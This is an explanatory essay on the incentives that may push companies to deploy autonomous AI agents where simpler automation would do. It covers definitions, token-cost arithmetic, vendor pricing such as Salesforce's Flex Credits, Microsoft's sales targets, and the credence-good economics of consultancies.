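# Incentives behind the unnecessary deployment of autonomous AI agents in companies

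## Agents, simpler automation, and what makes autonomy unnecessary

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model repeatedly chooses its next step and acts through tools until it determines that the task is done. Companies buy and build agents for work such as customer support, programming and expense processing. A script, a fixed sequence of steps or a single prompt to a model could also do some of this work, and critics suspect that the people who sell, recommend and commission agents have their own reasons for preferring them. Assessing that suspicion requires defining the simpler alternatives and what would make an agent more than a task needs.

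A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers let it act by describing tools to it, such as a search of the order database or a function that sends a payment. The model writes a call to a tool, and the surrounding software executes it and can return the result to the model as text. There is no agreement on how much of this a system must do to count as an agent. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, reports that some authors call any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of execution. The definition above is strict and based on control. Autonomy is likewise how much a system decides and does without a person or fixed code determining the step. A script that runs unattended all night has almost no autonomy, because fixed code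 determines its steps.

### One refund request, six ways to handle it

Take an online shop and a customer who wants money back for a kettle.

The simplest way to handle the request is with a fixed rule. The customer fills in a form, and code checks whether the parcel arrived within the last 30 days and the price was under $100. If both are true, the code pays the customer. Otherwise, it sends the request to a clerk. This is deterministic automation, in which software follows steps that the programmer has fully specified in advance and gives the same output for the same input.

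Suppose the shop's order system is twenty years old and can't connect to other software. The shop can then use robotic process automation (RPA), scripted software that repeats a person's clicks and keystrokes in existing programs. The script opens the order screen, copies the number, pastes it into the payment program and presses "refund", as the clerk used to. The person who recorded the script chose the steps, and they work only while the screens stay the same. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), which describes a support system in real use, calls such scripts brittle.

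Many customers write emails instead of filling in forms, and a single model call can handle these. A program sends the email to a language model and asks for one output, such as the order number, a category or a draft reply. The model interprets the text, but code or a clerk decides what happens next. Where the output goes matters a lot. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates on the automation platform n8n, notes that saving a model's reply as a Gmail draft preserves human control, while sending it directly hands the action over to the software.

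Several such calls in a row make a workflow, a process in which people or code fix the order of steps in advance, even if some steps call a language model. For the kettle refund, a model classifies the email as a refund request, code fetches the order, a model compares the customer's reason with the shop's policy and returns yes, no or unclear, and code pays the refund or passes the case to a clerk. The path can branch, but a person defined every branch in advance. Workflows can handle demanding tasks. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) describes one that assigns customs codes to goods. Its stages follow the tariff's structure, from chapter to heading to subheading. The system can check and repair its work within a stage, but it can't change the order of the stages.

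With an agent, the model chooses the steps and their order. The shop supplies a goal (settle this request within the refund policy) and tools for looking up orders, reading courier records, writing to the customer and paying out money. If the agent works under human approval, it must stop before paying so that a clerk can decide whether to pay. An agent acting alone pays without stopping, and staff see the payment only if they check the record afterwards.

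A firm that has decided to use an agent still has to decide how much autonomy to give it. The same model with the same tools can run with or without supervision, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends partly on what the tools can do. A system that can only call a calculator but runs unwatched in the background has low agency and high autonomy. Firms can also set autonomy more finely. The software in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* acts only above a calibrated confidence threshold and otherwise hands the screen back to the human operator.

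Product names are a poor guide to whether a system is an agent. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* describes a law firm's contract software as four agents in sequence, but the software fixes the order in which they run, so it is a workflow by the definition above. Some sellers even label chatbots and scripts as agents, which critics call agent washing.

### What the loop buys

An agent reads the situation, chooses an action, takes it, and reads the result before choosing again. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) defines agents by the same cycle, carried out "without a human scripting each step".

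In the kettle case, the model might look up the customer's order and find nothing under that name. The workflow described earlier would then pass the request to a clerk. The agent instead searches by delivery address and finds that the customer's son bought the kettle as a present. It opens the courier record, finds a note about a damaged parcel, refunds the son's card and files a claim with the courier. The loop lets the agent handle cases like this that nobody foresaw or wrote a branch for. Microsoft similarly says that agents can manage ambiguity that deterministic software cannot. Anthropic's white paper *Building Effective AI Agents* adds that agents can recover from errors, because the model receives the result of each action and can try a different one after a failure.

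Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from the developer of the Claude models, warns that agents bring higher costs and compounding errors. If each step is right 98% of the time and no errors are corrected, ten steps in a row will all be right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Correcting errors along the way improves that figure. The same calculation applies to a workflow with ten model steps, but the workflow's designer knows the number of steps in advance. In an agent, the model determines the number of calls, so neither the cost nor the risk of error is known beforehand, and engineers commonly set a maximum number of rounds.

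OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for work that involves nuanced decisions (such as refund approval), rule sets too tangled to maintain, or heavy reliance on unstructured text. These are all good reasons to use a language model, but none is enough on its own to justify letting the model choose the order of steps. One model call inside a workflow can decide whether a cracked spout falls under the refund policy. An agent is justified when nobody can tell in advance which facts a case will require. Anthropic's guide uses refund requests to illustrate routing, a workflow in which a classifier sends each message to a specialised process, though it also calls customer support a natural fit for agents. The two developers thus place similar tasks at different levels of autonomy, and both could be right for different companies.

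### When autonomy is unnecessary

An agent's autonomy is unnecessary when a less autonomous system could do the task to the required standard at the same or lower total cost. The total is the cost of building, running, maintaining and supervising the system, plus the expected harm from its mistakes. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of mistake multiplied by the damage it does, summed over all kinds of mistake.

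The fair comparison is between an agent and the least autonomous arrangement that meets the requirement, which is often a mixture, such as a rule for ordinary cases and a clerk for the rest. In an invented example, a shop gets 10,000 refund requests a year, and a rule settles 9,500 of them. The rule costs $2,000 a year to maintain, and a clerk handles the other 500 requests at $6 each, for a total of $5,000. An agent that handles all 10,000 costs $5,500: $2,000 in model fees and upkeep, $2,000 for a person who checks a sample, and an expected $1,500 in wrong refunds beyond those the rule and the clerk would make. If both arrangements cost the same to build, the agent's autonomy is unnecessary, though by a small margin. If the shop instead sells custom furniture and the rule settles only 7,000 requests, the clerk's bill rises to $18,000 and the total to $20,000. The agent would then be cheaper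 even if its own costs doubled to $11,000.

Real firms rarely have such clean numbers. Maintenance can favour the agent because long rule sets are expensive to update, and so can building, if a page of instructions replaces months of programming. Supervision and expected harm tend to count against the agent, and they are easier to leave out of a budget than a software bill. In *AI Agents at work*, Nominacher and Allgood tell companies to model costs and benefits before they deploy agents, and list testing and recruitment among the upfront costs. Nominacher is co-chief executive of Celonis, which sells process intelligence, and the article recommends process intelligence as a foundation for agents.

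On this definition, an agent's success or failure does not settle whether it was necessary. The kettle shop's agent could pay correct refunds all year and still be unnecessary, because the rule and the clerk would have done as well for less. If it failed, the shop's order data may have been so bad that a script would have failed too. A task may also require autonomy that the model is not good enough to supply, so an agent's failure in the furniture shop would not be evidence that a rule would have sufficed.

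A firm could settle whether a task needs an agent by trying a simpler system on the same cases. The baselines that vendors suggest usually make a different comparison. Microsoft's *Business plan for AI agents* tells firms to record current performance first and to pause a pilot that misses its targets, which compares the agent with whatever the firm does now. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) proposes a single agent as the baseline, so that engineers can see whether a more elaborate workflow improves on it. Both comparisons are sensible, but neither would show that a script could do the agent's job unless a script was already doing it.

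### The advice to start simple

The standard engineering advice is to start with the simplest system and add autonomy only when the task requires it. Anthropic published an influential version of this advice in 2024, after working with dozens of teams, the most successful of which had used simple patterns. Its guide recommends "finding the simplest solution possible" and notes that for many applications, single model calls supplied with relevant documents and examples are usually enough. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path.

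Anthropic sells the models that agents run on, and other sellers give much the same advice. Microsoft recommends regular code or non-generative models for clear, repeatable steps because it considers them faster, cheaper and more reliable. Google Cloud says agents can solve problems with predefined steps, but other approaches can be more efficient. It lists summarising a document, translating text and classifying customer feedback as tasks that don't need an agent. OpenAI says that where its three criteria do not clearly apply, "a deterministic solution may suffice", which leaves out the options between a deterministic solution and an agent.

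This agreement carries some weight, because companies that earn money from model use have an interest in giving the opposite advice. But the weight is limited, because candour also serves a seller whose customers may stop buying if their agents fail, and a page written for engineers doesn't show what salespeople promised. The principle can also be interpreted broadly in practice. One of Microsoft's examples of a good task for an agent is an expense process that reads receipts, checks policy rules, calls an approval service, records the decision and updates the finance systems, but a workflow could follow those steps in the same order. Elsewhere Microsoft urges firms to choose the lightest architecture that fits, but every option it lists is a Microsoft AI product.

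The meaning of "simple" has also shifted. The 2024 guide started with one model call, then moved to workflows and finally to agents. In its March 2026 guide, Anthropic still tells engineers to start with the simplest pattern that works, but advises them to try the task as a single agent first, with the steps written into the prompt, and to build a workflow only if that proves unreliable. An agent can now be the simplest option because it takes the least engineering. That may well be right for a task that only reads documents. But a system that is simple to build can still have a great deal of autonomy, and for a task that pays out money, the engineering effort saved has to outweigh the supervision required and the expected harm. OpenAI suggests rating each tool's risk by whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it requires and how much money is at stake.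 A refund tool would rank well above a document search on those criteria.

### Four explanations and four questions

Companies may deploy more autonomy than their tasks need because of the incentives of those who sell and use agents. Vendors' income can rise with use, and their sales targets may reward selling agents. Consultancies may earn more from a large agent project than from a modest script. Inside the buying firm, managers may want credit for adopting AI, and staff may raise their usage to look productive. The opposing view is that heavy use is a sound investment in skills and in systems that will bring returns as models improve. An incentive to oversell does not prove that anyone oversold, so these explanations need to be tested against what companies have done. The first question is whether simpler automation can do the same work. If it cannot, there is no excess autonomy for these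 incentives to explain. The second is how much autonomy companies have deployed. If they have deployed little, the excess is more in labels and budgets than in running systems. The third is whether cancelled and failing projects show that firms chose the wrong kind of system or that they built the right kind badly. The fourth is how much risk unneeded autonomy adds, because the case for heavy use as an investment has to account for that risk.

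## The case that vendors' pricing and sales targets push autonomy

Critics of AI vendors argue that sellers earn more when an agent does a task than when a rule does it, so they offer the agent, and customers end up with more autonomy than their work needs. For example, once a programmer has written a shop's refund rule, the shop can use it for thousands of refunds without paying a software company anything more, whereas it pays each time an agent handles the same request.

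The argument is even stronger for vendors that charge for business software per user. If an agent replaces a clerk, the vendor loses the income from the clerk's licence unless it can charge for the agent. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, offered customers an agreement that lets them convert user licences into credits for agents and back, as part of new pricing for Agentforce, its platform for building and running agents (Salesforce, 2025). The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* describes a wider move among software firms from subscriptions to charging for use and results.

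Suppliers further up the chain have a similar interest. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in February 2026 that "without tokens, there's no way to grow revenues", according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026), which counted 26 uses of "tokens" on the call. Salespeople can also have growth targets for agent products, and they get no credit towards those targets if the customer's own staff write a script instead.

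All this gives sellers a motive, but it leads to unnecessary autonomy only if their income rises with autonomy itself and buyers accept it. Both conditions depend on what the seller charges for.

### What each pricing model rewards

Under a licence, the customer pays a fixed fee per user, so each extra step an agent takes adds to the seller's computing costs but not its income. Once it has sold the licence, the seller therefore gains when agents take fewer steps. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists such a licence at $125 per user per month, with unmetered use of agents by employees, who therefore have no reason to limit their use.

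Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI charge by the token, with one rate for text a model reads, a higher rate for text it writes, and a reduced rate for text it has read recently. OpenAI bills token-based ChatGPT plans for companies this way. The customer pays for every step an agent takes, including wasted ones, and the developer profits from each step as long as the price exceeds the cost of computing.

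Other sellers charge for each action, meaning one use of a tool, such as looking up an order or updating a record. The seller earns more from each additional action, and the buyer pays even for useless ones. But the seller usually has to cover the tokens the model uses to decide what to do, so long reasoning that leads to a single action reduces its profit. Some vendors charge for both reasoning and actions. Celigo, which sells software for connecting business systems, deducts credits for model reasoning, tool calls and replies, so a run with more AI steps costs more.

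A seller that charges per conversation gains from having more conversations but fewer steps in each, because it bears the cost of any unnecessary step. The customer overpays for trivial conversations. Salesforce conceded this about its first pricing model, which charged the same $2 for asking when a shop opens as for getting help with a complex mechanical fault.

Outcome-based pricing shifts the most cost to the seller. The customer pays only when the agent reaches an agreed result, so the seller pays for failed attempts as well as wasted steps, and it profits more when the agent needs fewer steps.

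Many vendors are also buyers. Salesforce, for example, pays model developers for tokens and charges its own customers for actions. Its operations and finance chief, Robin Washington, said the company was working with partners to bring token prices down, Constellation Research reported. A long loop that earns money for a model developer can cost Salesforce money, so not all vendors have an incentive to make loops longer.

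### How a loop multiplies tokens

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls. The software around an agent therefore sends it the whole history at every step, including the instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the customer's email, and all earlier calls and results. Let C be the number of tokens in the fixed part (instructions and tool descriptions) and d the number that each step adds, counting the customer's request as the first addition. The first step reads C + d tokens, the second C + 2d, and the last of k steps C + kd. The sum is:

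total input = kC + dk(k + 1)/2

With C = 3,000, d = 1,000 and k = 10, the loop reads 30,000 + 55,000 = 85,000 tokens. A single call with the same instructions and request reads 4,000, so the loop reads about 21 times as much. Only 13,000 of the loop's tokens are new, and the other 72,000 are repeats.

The second term grows with the square of k, so long tasks cost disproportionately more. A task of twenty steps would require reading 270,000 tokens, over three times as many as a task of ten. *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, an article by Oz for the software company Upstash, also says that the bill grows with the square of a session's length.

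Developers can avoid much of this through prompt caching, in which the provider stores text that the model has just processed and charges less to read it again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and a small fraction of the normal price for each rereading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the prices of the company's leading public model as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. Storing text on that model therefore costs $10 per million tokens. If the model writes 300 tokens at each step, the refund request costs:

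| | Input tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 4,000 | $0.032 | $0.012 | $0.044 |
| Ten-step loop without caching | 85,000 | $0.680 | $0.120 | $0.800 |
| Ten-step loop with caching | 85,000 | $0.144 | $0.120 | $0.264 |

Caching removes almost four-fifths of the loop's input cost, which makes the loop six times as expensive as one call instead of 18 times. The effect is larger for long tasks. Input for a loop of 100 steps would cost $42.80 without caching and about $2.08 with it, and only half of that $2.08 would go on rereading. So Oz's square law, which describes an uncached agent well, is much less accurate for a cached one.

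Caching also makes supervision a little more expensive. If a clerk takes more than five minutes to approve the refund, the stored text expires and the next call has to store all of it again. Such a pause before the tenth step would raise the total from $0.26 to about $0.38. Anthropic also offers storage for an hour, at twice the normal input price, which would make the total $0.34.

A shop would probably not use the most expensive model for refunds. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, the same cached loop costs about $0.19 on Claude Opus 5, and a single call costs just under $0.03. The dollar gap is smaller, but the loop now costs seven times as much as the call, because the discount for rereading is smaller on that model.

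None of these charges is for autonomy itself. A company also pays for every call in a workflow with ten model calls. But the workflow's designer can decide in advance what each call needs to read. If each needs only the instructions and 1,000 tokens of material, the workflow reads 40,000 tokens, less than half as many as the agent without caching. The agent rereads its whole history at each call because nobody knows beforehand which parts will matter.

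The sums are also small for a task like this. For 10,000 refund requests a year on Fable 5.2, the cached loop costs $2,640 and the single call $440. The developer would gain $2,200 a year if the shop chose the agent, which would hardly justify a sales effort. The shop wouldn't care much about the difference either if it compares the agent's $0.26 per request with a clerk's $6. The incentive is much larger where agents run for hundreds of steps, as in programming, or where a company has enormous volumes.

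### The refund on Salesforce's price list

Salesforce launched Agentforce in autumn 2024 at $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added a charge per action, paid in Flex Credits. A pack of 100,000 credits costs $500, and each action uses 20 credits, or $0.10. It has since added a price of $2 per resolved query for its Help Agent, which answers customers' questions.

An ordinary refund might take three actions, in which the agent identifies the customer, retrieves the order and issues the refund. The kettle that the customer's son bought takes five: two searches, a look at the courier record, the refund and the claim. If all three prices were open to the shop, it would pay:

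| Case | Per conversation | Per action | Per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund, three actions | $2.00 | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| Ordinary refund, one fixed flow called by the agent | $2.00 | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| The son's kettle, five actions | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Two look-ups, then a clerk takes over | $2.00 | $0.20 | $0.00 |

Charging per action instead of per conversation cut the price of an ordinary refund by 85%, and an agent would have to take 20 actions before the old pricing became cheaper. But Salesforce now earns money from each additional step, which it didn't before. The shop, for example, pays $0.10 for the search by name that found nothing. In one of Salesforce's own worked examples, a field technician's agent looks up appointment slots twice, and Salesforce charges for both look-ups.

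The second row of the table matters most for the argument about autonomy. In Salesforce's software, a flow is a process with fixed steps, so it is deterministic automation unless a step calls a model. *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model* (2026), an independent guide that draws on Salesforce's help pages, lists calling a flow among the billed actions. It quotes Salesforce as counting each standard action once, "irrespective of the number of tokens processed", and says the same of custom actions. Nebula Consulting's *Agentforce Flex Credits Explained* also says that running a flow uses credits, while a plain reply to "Thanks!" does not.

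Salesforce earns $0.10 whether an agent calls a fixed flow or takes a step that requires a lot of reading and reasoning. The flow needs little or no work from a model, so Salesforce keeps more of the $0.10. The buyer benefits from flows too, because combining three actions into one flow cuts the bill to a third. Neither side gains from having the model work out the steps of an ordinary refund. But Salesforce does gain from having an agent call the flow, because there is no action charge when the flow starts from a customer submitting a web form. The pricing therefore encourages companies to put an agent in front of their existing automation much more than it encourages them to replace that automation.

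Salesforce's terms have since moved further towards credits. In October 2026 its pricing page described paying by conversation as an option for existing customers. By November, according to the independent guide, the page gave no price for conversations and buyers were asked to get in touch. In September Salesforce also launched three editions of its sales software that bundle credits with licences. They cost $195, $395 and $550 per user per month and include 500,000, 1 million and 2.75 million credits a year, respectively, for the whole organisation.

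The largest bundle covers 137,500 actions. Until the customer has used them, another action costs nothing extra, and unused credits expire under Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026). A prepaid bundle therefore gives the buyer as little reason to limit an agent's actions as an unmetered licence does, and the expiry date gives it a reason to use more. Salesforce profits in the short run if the credits go unused, and in the longer run if the customer uses them up and buys more.

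Salesforce is now extending these charges to agents it did not sell. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported in October 2026 that the company planned to make businesses register outside agents, as a step towards charging for what they do. The June 2026 rate card had a line for outside software that starts a fixed flow, with the price to be announced. By the end of August, a single line for any such interaction had replaced it, also without a price.

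LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported in December that Salesforce distinguishes between two kinds of outside agent, and that the more autonomous kind will use up credits when it connects through Salesforce's MCP server, a standard connection point for agents. Here the price does depend on autonomy, so Salesforce gains when customers run the more autonomous kind, but those customers also have a reason to choose the other. The Information's *How Salesforce's Claude 'Tax' Backfired With Customers* describes customers' representatives complaining about having to pay both Anthropic and Salesforce.

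### Paying for results

Charging per resolution comes closest to removing the incentive to add steps. Salesforce receives $2 per resolution, however many actions and data queries the Help Agent uses. If a fixed flow can settle a return, Salesforce gets the same $2 and saves the cost of running the model.

Much then depends on what counts as a resolution. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin asked Prasad Raje, who runs the product at Salesforce, for the definition. Raje said the customer and the agent must have exchanged at least two turns of messages, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The session must also end without a request for a human, unless that feedback is explicitly positive. If the customer falls silent, the session counts as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone.

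Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next". The shop could therefore pay $2 for a customer it has lost. This pricing rewards a seller for agents that settle queries, but also, to some extent, for agents that customers quietly give up on. Salesforce limits the second incentive by not charging when a customer asks for a human or complains, and it offers transcripts to buyers who dispute a charge.

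The buyer also pays a large premium to avoid the risk of paying for failed attempts. The $2 price of one resolution would buy 20 actions. If a typical query takes three actions, paying per resolution is cheaper only when the agent resolves fewer than 15% of queries. A buyer with a reasonably competent agent would spend less by paying per action, even with some actions wasted.

Outcome pricing changes the seller's incentives only after the sale. In the invented shop from the previous section, a rule settled 9,500 of the year's refund requests and cost $2,000 to maintain. If an agent resolved those requests at $2 each, the shop would pay $19,000. The seller has a reason to make that agent efficient, but a stronger reason to sell it to a shop that could have used the rule. Atlassian's *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions* describes a similar charge per resolution, and the same reasoning applies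 there.

### A count of tasks instead of tokens

In February 2026 Salesforce introduced the agentic work unit, its own measure of how much agents do. It offered the unit as a remedy for counting tokens, which had become a popular sign of AI adoption even though staff can run up tokens to look productive. "You can burn a million tokens and create no positive outcome for your company", Sanjna Parulekar of Salesforce said in an interview with Martin, in *What Does Salesforce Really Think of 'Tokenmaxxing'?*

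Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines the unit as one discrete task accomplished by an agent, which can be a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool invoked. This definition is so broad that the refund for the son's kettle would seem to produce at least five units, including one for the search that found nothing, while a rule that pays an ordinary refund without an agent produces none.

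Parulekar described a unit closer to a result. In her example, a customer who wants styling advice needs the model, but a customer returning a dress needs only the returns workflow the retailer has had for years. For the return, Salesforce's software bypasses the model, uses no tokens, and still counts the return as work. If the unit works like that, it at least does not favour a step by the model over a fixed one. It still leaves out any return that the retailer's workflow handles without Salesforce's agent.

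Patrick Stokes, another Salesforce executive, told investors that the unit mainly lets Salesforce compare the tokens each customer uses with the work done, and offer help to those who use many tokens for little work. This is a sensible check on waste in the model. A customer can improve its ratio and save money by getting the same work done with fewer tokens, but it can also improve the ratio by splitting one flow into three, which saves no one money.

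Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* warned that the unit could be another vanity metric, since Salesforce designed the formula, decides what counts as a unit and controls the benchmarks. Constellation Research, however, called it a great start for a discussion. Customers seem less interested in the unit. Parulekar said most preferred their own measures, such as customer satisfaction and the share of cases that never reach staff.

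The rate card has no charge per work unit, so the unit matters more for what Salesforce tells investors than for what it bills. The company reported 771 million units in one quarter and 1.6 billion in the next. Agents that serve customers accounted for 232 million of the 1.6 billion, or about one-seventh. These figures show that customers are running a lot of Salesforce's AI, but not how much of that activity needed an agent. Because Salesforce publishes them every quarter, it has a reason to want the next figure to be higher.

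### Microsoft's sales targets

A seller's price list shows what it would gain, but its sales targets are better evidence of what it asks its staff to do. The best-known case is Microsoft's. The Information reported in late 2025 that several Microsoft divisions had lowered their sales growth targets for certain AI products, including agents, after many salespeople missed their goals in the financial year that ended in June. Its sources were two salespeople in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, who said the company rarely lowers quotas for specific products.

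According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pushes back on report claiming it cut AI sales targets*, The Information reported that fewer than 20% of salespeople in one US unit met a target of 50% growth in sales of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Microsoft reportedly cut another group's growth target from 100% to 50%. Microsoft told CNBC that it had not changed its overall targets, and said that The Information had confused growth with quotas.

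It is disputed whether Microsoft cut the quotas, but either way its salespeople had ambitious growth targets for Foundry, a platform for agents. These targets gave them a reason to suggest Foundry to customers who might be served as well by a script. No report shows that any salesperson did so, and the sale of a platform would not reveal what the customer then built on it. Microsoft's own guidance recommends regular code for clear, repeatable steps.

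The missed targets count against the stronger claim that vendors can sell agents to customers at will. If they could, more than a fifth of that unit would have met its targets. The targets may have been too high, since 50% growth in a year is a lot to ask of any product. But the customers who didn't buy as expected were evidently able to refuse one of the world's most powerful software companies.

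### Buyers who pay and buyers who don't

Customers have also pushed back on price. Futurum's *Salesforce Announces Flex Credit Pricing* notes that some organisations balked at the original charge for Agentforce, and within about half a year of the launch Salesforce offered an alternative that made simple tasks much cheaper. Under usage-based pricing, the seller earns more from each extra step, but the buyer pays for it and so has a reason to remove it that a licence would not provide. The independent guide to Salesforce's credits points out that an agent costs twice as much if it runs four actions where two would do. AT&T, which was using 8 billion tokens a day, reorganised its system around small models, according to Constellation Research.

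Model developers also compete on price. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 for the previous version, and a fortieth as much for cached text. A company that wanted only to maximise the bill for a given task would be unlikely to discount cached text so steeply. Cheaper steps make it easier for customers to run longer loops, and Anthropic may well earn more in total as a result, but the extra revenue would come from customers who found the loops worth buying.

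Saving money this way requires someone who sees the bill and can change the design. Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* warned in 2025 that credits, though more transparent than a price per conversation, would be harder to predict at first. Salesforce gives customers a tool that tracks credits by agent and action and can send alerts. The independent guide found no hard spending cap in Salesforce's instructions for the tool, and a customer's request for one was still open in October 2026. Celigo's limit on agents' actions only triggers a warning email to the customer, and the agents keep running.

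The bill also excludes the cost of supervising the agent and of refunds it issues by mistake, so usage-based pricing discourages wasteful steps more than it discourages companies from using an agent at all.

Vendors are most likely to succeed in pushing agents when the person who chooses the agent does not pay for it. An employee with an unmetered licence can send every small question to an agent at no cost to the department. A head of customer service may have credits that another department bought and that expire in March. A developer can build an agent in an afternoon on the company's account and leave the bill to the team that runs it for the next three years. In each case, the person choosing the agent has no budgetary reason to resist the seller's pitch, and would save nothing by asking for a refund rule, even if it saved the company money.

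## The case that consultancies recommend more than clients need

A company that distrusts a vendor's pitch can ask a consultancy what to buy, but many consultancies also build the systems they recommend. If the kettle shop hires one to sort out its refunds, the consultants study the requests, tell the shop whether it needs a rule or an agent, and offer to build it. They usually earn more if they recommend an agent. Critics suspect that this affects their advice, and economists have long studied the same suspicion about doctors and car mechanics.

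### Services whose buyers cannot judge them

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of a credence good, a service whose buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed as much as they bought. For example, a driver whose mechanic has replaced the engine can tell that the car runs, but not whether a smaller repair would have been enough.

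*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways in which an expert can exploit this ignorance. In undertreatment, the customer needs a big job and gets a small one. The kettle shop might get a chatbot that can't settle its refunds. In overtreatment, the customer needs a small job and gets a big one, such as an agent where a rule would do. In overcharging, the customer needs and gets a small job but pays for a big one, as when a seller bills a script as an agent, which is a form of agent washing.

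Customers notice undertreatment because their problem remains, but they may never notice overcharging or overtreatment. Overcharging is cheaper for the expert than overtreatment, since a mechanic who can bill for a new engine without fitting one has no reason to fit it. Overtreatment therefore becomes a concern mainly when customers can check what they received. A client whose engineers can see whether a model chooses the steps is fairly safe from agent washing, but the engineers can't tell from that check whether the agent was necessary.

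There is evidence from medicine that experts' incentives affect the services they provide. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite research showing that the frequency of caesarean births responds to the difference in fees between caesarean and normal deliveries.

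Agents are less of a credence good than surgery, however, because a client can test whether something simpler would work. A shop can try a simple rule on last year's refund requests, whereas a patient who has had an appendix removed can't find out whether they would have recovered without the operation. The client is left not knowing whether it needs an agent only if nobody runs that test, and a consultancy that hopes to build the agent has little reason to suggest it.

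### When honest advice pays

Suppose a consultancy can offer a client either of two systems. It can build a fixed workflow for $60,000 and charge $80,000, for a profit of $20,000. Or it can build a programme of agents for $750,000 and charge $1 million, for a profit of $250,000. Seven in ten clients need only the workflow, but they can't tell whether they are among the seven. (The figures are invented.)

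A consultancy that cares only about its profit on the job recommends agents to every client. Seven in ten clients then pay $920,000 more than they needed to. Of that, $690,000 is wasted on the extra cost of building agents instead of a workflow. Averaged over all clients, the waste is $483,000 each.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that honest advice can survive if the expert makes the same profit on each treatment, measured in money rather than as a percentage of the price. In the example, the consultancy earns 25% of the price on both jobs, so it makes more money on the big one and prefers it.

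If the consultancy instead charged $250,000 above cost for either job, clients would pay $310,000 for the workflow and still pay $1 million for the agents. The consultancy would earn as much as before and have no financial reason to prefer either system. The average client would pay $517,000 instead of $1 million. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, clients can work out from the prices what an expert will recommend, so experts gain by voluntarily setting prices that earn them the same profit on both services. Competition then drives that profit down to zero.

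Few clients would want to pay $310,000 for something that cost $60,000 to build. It is more practical to pay one firm for the diagnosis and another to build, much as many countries separate prescribing drugs from selling them. If an independent diagnosis cost $50,000, it would save the average client in the example $594,000 compared with buying agents by default.

Other arrangements besides equal profit can also keep experts honest. If the expert must solve the problem and receives the same price whichever treatment it uses, it will choose the cheapest adequate one. If clients can both check the work and hold the expert liable for an inadequate job, the expert will advise them honestly as long as the big job earns the expert no more profit than the small one.

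These results depend on demanding assumptions, one of which is that clients are alike. If they differ, an expert with market power may diagnose some of them properly and sell the big job to the rest without a serious diagnosis. Another is that clients know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call "obviously a very strong assumption". A client who doesn't know what an agent costs to build can't work out which job the consultancy would prefer to sell.

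The incentive also depends on how busy the consultancy is. If the agent programme takes 12.5 times as many weeks of staff time as the workflow, both jobs earn the same profit per week. A fully booked firm could fill those weeks with small jobs, so it has no reason to push the big one, but a firm with idle staff has a reason to. Consultancies have had idle staff recently. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026) describes two years of soaring revenue after the pandemic, followed by a sudden drop in fees and a wave of layoffs.

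### Who pays whom

In February 2026, OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with four consultancies to bring Frontier, its platform for building and running agents, to large companies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) help a client's leaders decide how to start using agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy and then connect Frontier to the client's systems. *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the firms will help sell the platform as well as install it.

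The roles of adviser and installer overlap. McKinsey's AI arm, QuantumBlack, integrates agents into clients' processes, and BCG's technology unit, BCG X, builds and deploys AI systems. All four firms can therefore both assess what a client needs and install it.

OpenAI described spending only by the consultancies, each of which is investing in a dedicated practice with staff certified on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI contributes technical resources, information about its product plans and access to its researchers. Neither OpenAI nor BCG disclosed any payment between the partners in their announcements, so it is not public whether the consultancies receive commissions or discounts when a client buys Frontier.

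Consultancies would have a motive to recommend agents even without a commission, because a practice staffed with certified specialists covers its costs only if clients want agents. In a rough parallel from medicine, Dulleck and Kerschbamer quote an estimate that an area with 10% more surgeons per head has about 3% more operations, other things equal.

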